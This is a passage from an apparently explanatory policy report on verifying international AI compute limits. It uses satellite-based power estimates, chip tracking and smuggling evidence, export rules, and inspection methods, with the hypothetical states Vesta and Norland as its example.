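The cooling overhead exists because lights and power supplies, as well as the computers, give off heat. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a facility's total power to the power of its computing hardware. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has better information.

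One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives them a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute through the towers, which converts to about 212 MW by standard industry formulas. With an illustrative cooling overhead of 1.1, the building's IT power would be about 191 MW and its total power about 230 MW.

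Omaha is one of only two cases in which Epoch AI could compare its estimate with the true cooling capacity, and the estimates were very accurate in both. In other cases the researchers had a less direct reference, such as a power figure calculated from the number of chips, and the estimates were 77 to 118 percent of the reference value. In theory the error could be much larger, because a unit's capacity can range from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the owner runs it.

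These results probably overstate the model's accuracy somewhat. Epoch AI notes that the largest error was originally higher and that it tuned the model using the reference data, so the comparison doesn't measure accuracy on unfamiliar sites. Reference values are also easiest to get where companies publish the most. Epoch AI generally expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value four times out of five, which may be too optimistic when the owner is secretive and the equipment is unfamiliar.

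Misidentifying the equipment can cause a larger error than the formula does. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a single building. The analysts knew that was unrealistic for a building of its size and later found the cause. A 50 percent error might have looked plausible and gone unnoticed.

### The two Colossus sites

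Estimates of a data center's power capacity based on its cooling equipment can have wide margins of error. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI used this method to estimate the capacity of xAI's first Colossus data center in Memphis at roughly 200 to 500 MW, against a published capacity of 300 MW. If an agreement capped sites at 400 MW, this estimate alone could not show whether Colossus complied.

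Other evidence can narrow such a range. The Memphis utility said one new substation at the site would supply 150 MW. The Federation's analyst saw a third substation of about the same size in the images and inferred that it would supply another 150 MW, which matched the utility's plans. Observers also used overhead images to count the site's gas turbines during a dispute over permits. At Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of power per building, from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

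Company disclosures provide another check, but they are often less independent than they seem. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists the first site at 340 MW of IT power and about 230,000 chips. In May 2026 Anthropic, which had agreed to rent the whole site, put it at more than 300 MW and over 220,000 chips. The figures agree well, but Epoch AI had taken its chip counts partly from Elon Musk's posts, so the match is stronger evidence for Musk's numbers than for the method of counting fans.

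The second site provides a somewhat better test. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that by June 2026 the visible cooling equipment there could support about 850 MW of IT power and the power equipment about 900 MW. Epoch AI calculated 946 MW from figures in a stock market filing by SpaceX, which now owns xAI, so the cooling estimate was about 10 percent too low. This was not a blind test, because the analysts had the filing when they made the comparison, but it does show the method working at a very large site.

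Cooling equipment can also be a poor guide to the number of chips at a site while the site is changing. In September 2025, after some chillers had disappeared from the first Colossus site, Epoch AI cut its estimate for the site from 340 to 268 MW. It restored the higher figure in November, when a new substation was due to start supplying the building. The lower figure may have been right for those weeks, but concluding that a similar share of the chips had left would have been a mistake.

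### From megawatts to FLOP

To estimate the number of chips from a site's power, analysts need to know how much power each chip uses, including its share of the power for servers and networking. For most chips not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's rated power by 1.74. A chip rated at 1,000 watts therefore needs 1,740 watts, and a site with 174 MW of IT power could run 100,000 of them.

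The type of chip is usually harder to establish than the power. When the owner has not disclosed it, Epoch AI looks at which chips the company was acquiring about three months before the building opened. For example, it would assume that a Microsoft data center opened in the second quarter of 2025 held Nvidia's B200. At the Ulanqab campus, Epoch AI assumes Huawei chips and estimates the equivalent of 123,000 H100s. With the mix of Nvidia chips at Colossus 2, the same 221 MW would provide the equivalent of about 260,000. A state that had smuggled in better chips could therefore have twice the compute estimated from the photograph.

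Chips improve quickly, so an analyst who assumes a new site uses last year's chips will underestimate its compute, even if the owner is honest. Epoch AI has found that the record for power at a single site doubles every ten months, while the record for compute doubles every seven. These rates imply that compute per megawatt at the leading sites grows by roughly 40 percent a year, and the analyst's estimate will be low by a similar amount.

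Suppose now that Vesta wants to know how soon a cluster could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, about a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. In February 2025 the first Colossus site had 200,000 chips, all H100s or the closely related H200s. Each has a top speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. If they average 40 percent of that during training, the cluster delivers:

200,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^19 FLOP per second

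Dividing 10^26 by this speed gives 1.25 million seconds, or about 14.5 days.

Vesta would be less sure of the number of chips if it had to infer that number from power. Epoch AI calculates that these 200,000 chips needed 278 MW, or 1.39 kW each. If Vesta's analysts estimated the 278 MW from images, any error in that figure would directly change their estimate of the run's length. The last two rows of the table apply the range for Colossus, which was two-thirds to five-thirds of the published capacity.

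| True power compared with the estimate | Chips | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 200,000 | 14.5 |
| Lower by a factor of 1.4 | 143,000 | 20.3 |
| Higher by a factor of 1.4 | 280,000 | 10.3 |
| Two-thirds as high | 133,000 | 21.7 |
| Five-thirds as high | 333,000 | 8.7 |

Other assumptions matter about as much. If the chips average 30 percent of top speed instead of 40, the run takes 19 days instead of 14.5. Epoch AI believes that most leading developers now train with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but let an H100 work about twice as fast. At 40 percent of that higher speed, the run would take just over a week. Under the original assumptions but with only half of the cluster, it would take 29 days.

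These errors can compound. If the true power were 1.4 times the estimate and the chips delivered twice as much compute per watt as Vesta assumed, the run would take about five days. A FLOP limit is therefore hard to police from photographs, because the same image is consistent with runs of very different sizes. But under almost any plausible combination of errors, a large cluster could finish the run within weeks, and that may be all Vesta needs to know to plan its response.

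### How much the images can settle

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the role of computing power in AI policy, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to a summary of their argument by the Federation of American Scientists, the number of chips, their type and the site's power consumption are all difficult to determine from images. The Federation agrees that images cannot show chips under a roof, but says they are still valuable for checking construction and making broad estimates of capacity.

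The two positions are closer than they sound, since the Federation also calls the energy estimates approximations. The evidence on power capacity has changed since 2024. The results from Omaha and Colossus 2 suggest that a careful analyst can usually estimate it reasonably well, at least in the United States. Heim and Pilz's doubts about chip type have held up much better. At Ulanqab, Epoch AI still has to infer the type from what Chinese buyers can obtain.

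The number of chips falls in between, because it depends on both the power and the type of chip. The Federation suggests that images taken during construction could help by showing, on the bare foundations, how many rows of racks the builder has planned. Its case studies did not test this.

Heim and Pilz were also right that actual consumption, which differs from capacity, is hard to see. Epoch AI estimates that data centers use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. Spinning fans show that a data center is running but give only a rough idea of how heavily it is being used.

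### What heat could add

Thermal cameras might help measure a cluster's power use, since the more power a cluster draws, the more heat it has to shed. Epoch AI already uses thermal images from drones to judge when some sites start operating. A state can't easily fly drones over a rival's data centers, so it would need to measure the heat from orbit.

The resolution of older thermal satellites is too coarse for this. Landsat satellites have a resolution of 100 meters (*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, 2026), so the Ajman data center, which covers 100,000 square meters, would take up only about ten pixels. HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. It would cover the same area with about 8,000 pixels, which should be enough to distinguish one group of chillers from the next.

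SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), a marketing article from two months before the launch, promises investors that such images can show a data center starting up, often days or weeks before any announcement. It also claims that the images reveal which substations and cooling units are under load. If this works as described, Vesta could tell a finished but empty building from a working one, and might notice that half of a campus was idle.

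The article's example, however, is a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, which trains no AI models. Heat alone can show that machines are running there, but not what they are for. SatVu also says that its monitoring works regardless of weather, which is doubtful because thick cloud blocks infrared light. The company gives no margin of error for converting heat into megawatts. This conversion is difficult because a thermal camera records surface temperature, which wind and sunshine also affect. Cooling towers add to the difficulty because they lose much of their heat by evaporating water, so they may look cooler than chillers removing the same amount of heat.

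Independent tests have not yet confirmed these claims. After HotSat-2's launch, the Federation of American Scientists left thermal imaging of data centers to future research, though it expected useful signs of heat to be visible. In a convincing test, analysts would estimate a site's load from a series of thermal images, then compare their estimates with meter readings they had not yet seen. Until someone publishes such a test, Vesta should treat thermal images as a promising way to tell whether a cluster is running, but not yet as a way to measure its load.

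### Months to build, days to run

The notice Vesta gets of a new cluster varies a good deal. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports construction times from just over a year to about 3.6 years among the sites Epoch AI tracks. Some builders have been faster. The table uses Epoch AI's dates for three sites. Its last column shows how long the first substantial cluster at each site would take to perform 10^26 FLOP, with the same assumptions about speed as before.

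| Site | Work first visible | First substantial cluster running | Construction time | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | April 2024 | September 2024 (100,000 H100 equivalents) | 4 months | 29 days |
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | October 2025 (278,000) | 8 months | 10 days |
| Huawei Horinger | October 2023 | June 2025 (19,000) | 20 months | 152 days |

xAI saved time at both Colossus sites by using existing buildings. The first visible sign of work at Colossus 1 was a new road beside an old factory, which would have meant little to anyone who did not already know the plan. Vesta can give useful notice only once its analysts recognize a site, which may be months after work begins. A builder in a hurry can also add chips to a finished hall. Colossus 1 went from 100,000 chips to 200,000 in less than six months.

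As clusters grow, a training run of a given size takes less and less time. At its November 2026 size, Colossus 2 would pass 10^26 FLOP in under three days. It has grown since, and a newer edition of Epoch AI's directory lists it at 1,246 MW, which makes it the largest site by power, ahead of New Carlisle.

Outside monitoring therefore gives Vesta the most useful warning before the cluster is finished. After that, more frequent satellite images would not help much, because the buildings look the same whether the chips inside are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. So Vesta has to threaten its response while Norland is still building, or find a way to learn what the chips are doing once they are running.

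## Searching for undeclared clusters and tracking chips

Every estimate in the previous section started from a known site. Vesta's analysts had a photograph of the right building and had to work out what the machines inside could do. If Norland has an undeclared cluster, they must first find the building among all the others in the country. They also have no obvious point to stop searching, because finding nothing is reassuring only if the search was thorough.

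Vesta can search for the building that houses an undeclared cluster, or it can track chips from the factory onward and investigate any that go missing. Most proposals for international agreements include some of both.

### Looking for the building

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the smallest cluster that satellites are useful for finding at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100 equivalents. A cluster of that size fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters but needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside such a small building is unusual. Smaller clusters can use the same cooling equipment as ordinary buildings.

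The table shows how the visible signs diminish. Its last two columns show how long each cluster, again running at 40 percent of top speed, would take to reach the lowest and highest training limits among the draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared.

| H100 equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling visible from outside | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
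| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large plant | 7 hours | 289 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as at a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 289 days | 790 years |

Whether satellites can detect violations of an agreement therefore depends heavily on the agreement's compute limit. A cluster small enough to escape notice would take many years to exceed a limit of 10^27 FLOP, but could exceed a limit of 10^24 in days. The draft with the lower limit, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would also require monitoring of every cluster above 16 H100s, a threshold about 600 times smaller than the smallest cluster satellites can reliably detect.

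The evidence for the 10 MW figure is thin. It comes from a program Joshua Clymer wrote to recognize data centers in satellite images. The program detected every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The figure also applies only to data centers that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders cannot rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, though the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

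Clymer's program judged images of places that someone had already chosen. Searching a whole region is harder, as Marcum, Davis and colleagues at the University of Missouri found when they looked for Chinese surface-to-air missile sites. They trained a neural network on fewer than 100 known sites, and it was 98 percent accurate in tests. When they ran it on 19.6 million image tiles from southeastern China, it flagged about 9,300, or fewer than one in 2,000. Most of those were very probably false alarms or repeated views of the same place, and somebody still had to sort them. Data centers would probably be harder to find, because their layouts vary and they look much like warehouses.

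Aircraft can take sharper pictures from better angles, but only over countries that let them in. Their pictures also show only the outside of a building. The Federation of American Scientists warns that smaller data centers may occupy existing buildings or city blocks and have no clear visual signature.

### Electricity, insiders and intelligence

A data center draws power steadily day and night, while most offices and shops do not. Utility records can therefore reveal a site that looks ordinary from above. At 10 MW, the list of similar customers is manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers of that size worldwide, to which Vesta would have to add cryptocurrency mines and factories that run around the clock. (The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone, the largest using up to 500 MW.) A 0.1 MW cluster, however,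 is lost among millions of ordinary commercial customers. This method also needs the utility's cooperation, which a rival state can refuse, and it misses any site that generates its own power.

The people who build, wire, supply or use a cluster can reveal it, whatever its size. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, recommend programs that reward and protect whistleblowers, along with staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. They favor these methods partly because the methods require little new technology. They are less sure how well the methods work, since that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

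The chance of a report depends heavily on how many people know about the cluster. If 200 people know about Norland's cluster and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent. With 20 people, it is 18 percent. Even these figures overstate Vesta's chances of a tip-off, because they treat each person's decision as independent and Norland would choose staff it expected to stay quiet.

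Intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept messages and break into computer networks without Norland's permission, and may find things that no satellite could. But agencies are often unwilling to show how they know something, and Baker and colleagues point out that other governments then have trouble checking the claim. An agency's tip may be enough for Vesta to prepare but not to persuade its allies to join in sanctions.

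### Two clusters among a thousand sites

All these methods sometimes flag the wrong building. Suppose Vesta has a list of 1,000 candidate sites in Norland, two of which are secret clusters. Its test catches 90 percent of secret clusters and wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent sites. On average, it will flag 1.8 of the two clusters and 49.9 of the 998 innocent sites, so only about 3.5 percent of the roughly 52 flagged sites are secret clusters.

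The test is fairly accurate, but innocent sites outnumber clusters by 499 to 1, so even with a small error rate, most of the sites it flags are innocent. A longer list makes this worse. If Vesta searched 20,000 candidates for two much smaller clusters, the same test would produce about 1,000 false alarms.

Vesta can do much better by checking the flagged sites against a different source. The next table assumes that the sources have the same error rates and that their errors are unrelated.

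| Sources that flag the site | Real clusters left | False alarms left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 2 | 998 | 0.2% |
| One | 1.8 | 49.9 | 3.5% |
| Two | 1.6 | 2.5 | 39% |
| Three | 1.5 | 0.1 | 92% |

A single source that caught 99 percent of clusters and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of other sites would leave Vesta with about 12 sites, 17 percent of them real clusters. Requiring two mediocre sources to agree would produce a list with a much higher share of real clusters, but it would miss more of them, because a cluster has to show up in both. With three sources, Vesta would lose about a quarter of the real clusters if it required all three to agree, so it should treat a missing signal as a reason to doubt that a site is a cluster, not as proof that it isn't one.

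Using several sources also makes a cluster harder to hide. If Norland's cluster has an even chance of escaping each of three independent sources, it has only a one in eight chance of escaping all of them.

Checking one source against another only works if the sources are independent. A cryptocurrency mine uses a lot of electricity around the clock and needs plenty of cooling, so it could look like an AI cluster in satellite images, thermal images and electricity records. Sales records for AI chips would be a better second check, because a cryptocurrency mine is unlikely to appear in them.

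Some sites will remain in doubt, and Vesta may then want a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspect site at short notice. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include such inspections. A visit can show whether a building contains AI chips, but someone must first choose which building to visit. In the example, inspecting every site that the first source flagged would mean about 50 wasted visits, and Norland would soon call them harassment. If Vesta checked the second source first, it would need about four visits in all. Norland could also refuse entry. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal as evidence of a violation, as nuclear inspectors sometimes do.

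### Counting the chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) would put more effort into tracking chips than into looking for secret data centers. They expect covert sites to be hard to detect, and the supply chain for chips is unusually narrow. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors, three companies make the specialized memory they use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips.

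Records from these suppliers can be checked against one another. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes estimates of how much memory, packaging and advanced processor output the main chip designers use. If memory makers sold far more memory than the known chips contain, somebody probably made chips that weren't counted. Such records work best for tracking new production. They give little information about where chips went after the first sale, and a state that makes its own chips may not share its factories' records.

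Public information already identifies the owners of most AI compute. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100 equivalents have a known corporate owner. Of the rest, 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners, counted as a group, and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Less is known about which buildings house the compute, and Epoch AI's map of sites still covers less than half of the total.

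The totals are also estimates, because chip companies rarely publish exact sales and analysts have to work backward from revenue and prices. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90 percent ranges, most with a high end about twice the low end. An inspector with the manufacturers' records could be much more accurate, but even a small error would matter.

Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 16 million were running. A 5 percent error in the sales count would be 1 million H100 equivalents, which is nearly as much compute as all of Colossus 2 had in November 2026 and enough to repeat the Grok 4 run in about two weeks. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If the stock grew at that rate throughout 2026, it would reach about 52 million by the end of the year, and a 5 percent error could hide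 2.6 million.

In April 2026 Epoch AI discovered an error of this size in its own data. It had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100 equivalents, or 5 percent. An inspector using those figures would have searched for chips that did not exist.

A real gap of a million chips would probably be spread out, with some chips in warehouses or in transit and others held by small buyers nobody had asked. If they were all in one cluster, they would need about 850 MW, and satellite analysts would have a good chance of finding the site. Small clusters are harder to detect. Ten thousand H100 equivalents are only 0.05 percent of a stock of 20 million, and no estimate based on revenue and prices can come close to that accuracy. To rule out a cluster of that size, Vesta would need a register of individual chips.

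### Checking where a chip is

A register must also be updated when chips move. Scher and Thiergart describe a simple method that needs no new technology but does require owners to let inspectors in. The inspectors count the chips at each declared data center and install cameras to check that none leave.

Alternatively, the chip can prove its own location. Servers in several known places send it a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret digital key. The time the reply takes limits how far away the chip can be. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending its message, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. A few measurements can show that a chip is in roughly the right country without revealing the exact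 building.

Scher and Thiergart identify the key as the main weakness. Anyone who extracted it could have another device respond in the chip's place, so the chip has to resist tampering by its owners, who may have a government's help. Baker and colleagues thought in 2025 that a determined state could probably get around verification features in chips until researchers had done much more work on them. Existing chips would also need an extra processor to take part.

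Starting with new chips would still be worthwhile because the stock grows so fast. If it kept growing 2.6-fold a year, chips sold before the register began would make up 38 percent of the total after one year and 15 percent after two. But a cluster hidden at the start would remain as powerful as before, and Vesta would still have to find it.

### Chips that went missing

Smuggling to China is the best test so far of how well outsiders can count chips that someone is trying to hide. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's AI compute and 3 percent of the world's. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

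The two largest alleged cases account for most of the documented total of almost 300,000. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of selling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company that sent much of it on to China. In the other, according to Bloomberg, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 does not prove that the missing chips went to China.

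Most of the smuggling in Epoch AI's estimate is therefore undocumented. Its analysts assume that known cases account for about a quarter of smuggled chips, but they consider anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. They based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be quite different from the rate for chip smuggling.

Researchers tried to reduce the uncertainty about how many chips had been smuggled into China by estimating the number in two ways. Evidence about chips leaving legal supply chains suggested 530,000 H100 equivalents, and evidence about sellers in China suggested 700,000. The second estimate drew on work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), which found 132 offers of banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The agreement between the two estimates is encouraging, but both rely heavily on journalists' reports and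 on guesses about how much the journalists missed.

Customs records are more independent because two governments record the same trade separately. Comparing them can reveal a discrepancy without an intercepted shipment or an informant. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion difference is consistent with large-scale smuggling through Malaysia. But customs officials can classify goods differently, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate, not proof of smuggling.

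None of this lets Washington identify which buildings the chips are in. If Epoch AI's central estimate is right, the smuggled chips could fill about eight sites like Huawei's Horinger. The Federal Reserve (2026) uses Epoch AI's data on Chinese clusters but treats the figures in it as a lower bound, because so much about China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

The evidence also tends to arrive late. Epoch AI notes a long delay between the US government's hold on shipments to the front company in the Supermicro case and the public charges. Officials clearly knew something before the charges, but rivals and allies who depended on public information did not. Even good accounting may reveal a diversion only after the chips have been running for months, too late to stop a training run that takes weeks.

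### Chips that never moved

A Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could still rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips after the export controls. Data centers there could sell computing time to customers in China. A location check would have found the chips where their owners said they were, but it would not have shown who was using them.

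In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, moved to close this gap by issuing a rule on remote access that took effect on November 19. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the existing restrictions.

The rule requires a license for data centers anywhere in the world that use American-controlled chips to give companies from China or certain other countries access to a large amount of compute. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the number of bits in each calculation. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* rates an H100 at about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule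 applies to linked data centers together, includes access through intermediaries, and can apply to chips that are already installed. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now generally need a license too, unless the buyer is American-owned.

A cluster of 760 H100s is far too small to find by satellite, and the chips a customer rents may be a small share of those in a much larger data center. The rule therefore relies on suppliers, who must ask whether a foreign data center has Chinese customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* had argued for such checks because without them the US government could not know how Chinese companies were using rented compute. The checks should catch customers who rent openly, but they will be less effective against customers whose ownership is unclear, and they do not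 reveal what anyone is running.

It is too early to know how well the rule works. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that existing providers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The rule's legal basis is also open to doubt. BIS used to advise that selling computing time was not an export, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency had asked Congress for a new law on the subject, apparently because it thought it needed one.

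Malaysia may supply a useful second source. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials could check one figure against the other. If a company imports 50,000 chips but its data centers draw only enough power for 30,000, officials have a good reason to ask about the other 20,000.

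### What a complete count would still miss

Even if Vesta knows where every large cluster is, it could still misjudge what Norland can do. The size of the largest cluster matters less if developers can split training across smaller clusters, train with less compute, or do more of the work after training.

Distributed training lets engineers train one model across several data centers. They normally keep the chips close together, but methods that need less communication make it possible to use sites farther apart. Scher and Thiergart worry that sites with as few as 5,000 chips could be combined for a large run, so inspectors might have to watch even fairly small data centers. The new American rule already counts linked data centers together.

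Developers with nothing to hide still build ever larger single sites, which suggests that splitting up a run still has real drawbacks in late 2026, though these may not stop a violator. Scher and Thiergart expect developers to use a few large sites when training is unrestricted, and to spread out when an agreement forbids it. Today's data centers are therefore a poor guide to what cheating would look like. Writing in July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten also treat low-bandwidth training as a growing problem but do not estimate how quickly it is advancing.

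Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Suppose the requirement halves every year. A model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 2.5 × 10^25 in two years, and an agreement that still set its limit at 10^26 would no longer prevent anyone from building it. After a little over three years, a cluster of 10,000 H100 equivalents could do in the same time what takes 100,000 today. Norland would then need only a cluster at the limit of what satellites can find, rather than one that is difficult to hide.

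The compute needed to train a model of a given ability is clearly falling, but how fast is uncertain. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Those figures overstate the progress in algorithms, because chips have also become cheaper, and they cover running models rather than training them. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than it used for GPT-4.5, which is more direct evidence that the largest training run need not produce the best model.

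After the initial training run, developers may use more compute to train the model further on particular tasks, such as programming, or to let it work longer on each question. A limit that counts only the initial run misses both uses. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues therefore sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on later training, a tenth of its main limit. Checking compliance with this limit would be even harder, because smaller jobs take less time and fewer chips.

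OpenAI's clusters show how hard it is for an outsider to distinguish these uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that the company's compute grew from 103,000 H100 equivalents in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025, and that it used this compute for research and training as well as for answering customers. Chip counts also understate how fast the capacity to run models is growing. In November 2026 Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute had grown 2.6-fold. Vesta could have a perfect register of Norland's chips and still not know whether they were serving customers or improving a model that Norland had promised not to develop further.

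## Inspecting a known cluster, and what inspection gives away

Suppose Vesta has found every large cluster in Norland, and Norland has promised not to train any model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Norland's biggest site holds 200,000 H100s and could exceed that limit in about two weeks. Satellite images cannot show whether Norland is training such a model. Testing Norland's public chatbots would not prove that it has kept its promise either, because Norland doesn't have to release a model it has trained in secret.

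Vesta therefore needs information from inside the building, and it can get most of this only if Norland cooperates. Even if Norland is honest, it has a reason to refuse, because anyone who learns enough to clear it of cheating may also learn things that would help Vesta in a conflict.

### What Norland would have to prove

Norland would start with a declaration. It would list its large clusters and keep a log of the jobs each one runs, including the code, the data and the finished models. Baker and colleagues divide the checking that follows into four tasks:

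- confirm that the logged jobs really ran as described;
- confirm that those jobs kept to the rules;
- confirm that the known clusters ran no other large jobs;
- confirm that Norland has no undeclared clusters, which was the problem in the previous section.

A cheater will exploit whichever task Vesta does worst. If Vesta would spot a false log entry nine times in ten, but a job missing from the log only three times in ten, Norland will leave the job out, and better checks on the entries won't stop it. Norland could also split a forbidden run, doing half of it unlogged at a known cluster and half at a hidden one. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check at about half the agreement's overall limit, so that two smaller violations cannot add up to a large one.

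### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each a set of similar methods that could, if fully developed, do all four tasks on its own. The layers rely on different assumptions, so a trick that defeats one may fail against another.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep a signed record of what they run | A state that owns the chips may break the protection |
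| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips, for comparison with the log | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, and separate computers rerun parts of the logged work | Small jobs can hide in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations through protected channels | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
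| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepts and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

To check the log, Vesta could rerun short, randomly chosen stretches of the declared work and see whether the results roughly match. If 2 percent of the stretches are false, rerunning 150 gives a 95 percent chance of picking at least one, however long the log is. Both sides would have to trust the computers that do this. Vesta would supply and secure the machines so that Norland could not rig them, while Norland would guard the room and control everything that left it. Norland's code and models could then go in, and only a short answer such as "pass" would come out. Norland might still forge records that survive a rerun. Researchers have found tests for some forgeries,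 but Baker and colleagues list the general problem as unsolved.

Rerunning the log cannot reveal a job that Norland left out of it. To find one, Vesta would have to account for the chips' working hours. Power meters might show that declared jobs were taking longer than they should, that the chips were drawing more power than those jobs needed, or that the power rose and fell in a pattern that didn't match them.

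The accounting would have to be very accurate. At 40 percent of top speed, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. Norland's 200,000 chips supply 1.75 billion chip-hours a year. If Norland spread the run over a whole year, it would need only 4 percent of those chip-hours, so a 5 percent error in Vesta's accounts could hide the run. At a cluster the size of Colossus 2 in November 2026, the run would take 0.7 percent of the year's chip-hours.

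Network taps would give Vesta a second source of information. They would copy a random sample of the data moving between servers, and analysts would check whether it fitted the declared jobs. Norland would worry that the taps could also spy on it or sabotage the cluster. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides vet a simple, published design, scan the finished devices, take some apart and keep all of them off the internet.

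The most direct evidence would come from the chips. A feature called secure boot makes a chip run only approved system software, and that software could sign a record of every job with a secret key. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's data. Vesta could use it to test one of Norland's models without getting a copy.

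Hardware security has a poor record, though. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw once they have made the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

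### Ruling out most of the chips first

Scher and Thiergart, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, propose a way to reduce the amount of checking. Inspectors would first locate the AI chips, then exclude facilities that had the wrong kind of chip, or too few of the right kind, for a large training run. Only the remaining facilities would have to show what they were doing, and each would pass if it had too few unexplained chip-hours for a violation.

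Distributed training limits what inspectors can rule out, since several modest sites might train a model together. Scher and Thiergart's most promising answer is to limit the connections between chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to each other but only a very slow link to everything else. Such a group can still run a model that answers questions, because text takes up little data. It could not usefully join a large training run, because groups of chips in such a run must keep exchanging updates to the whole model.

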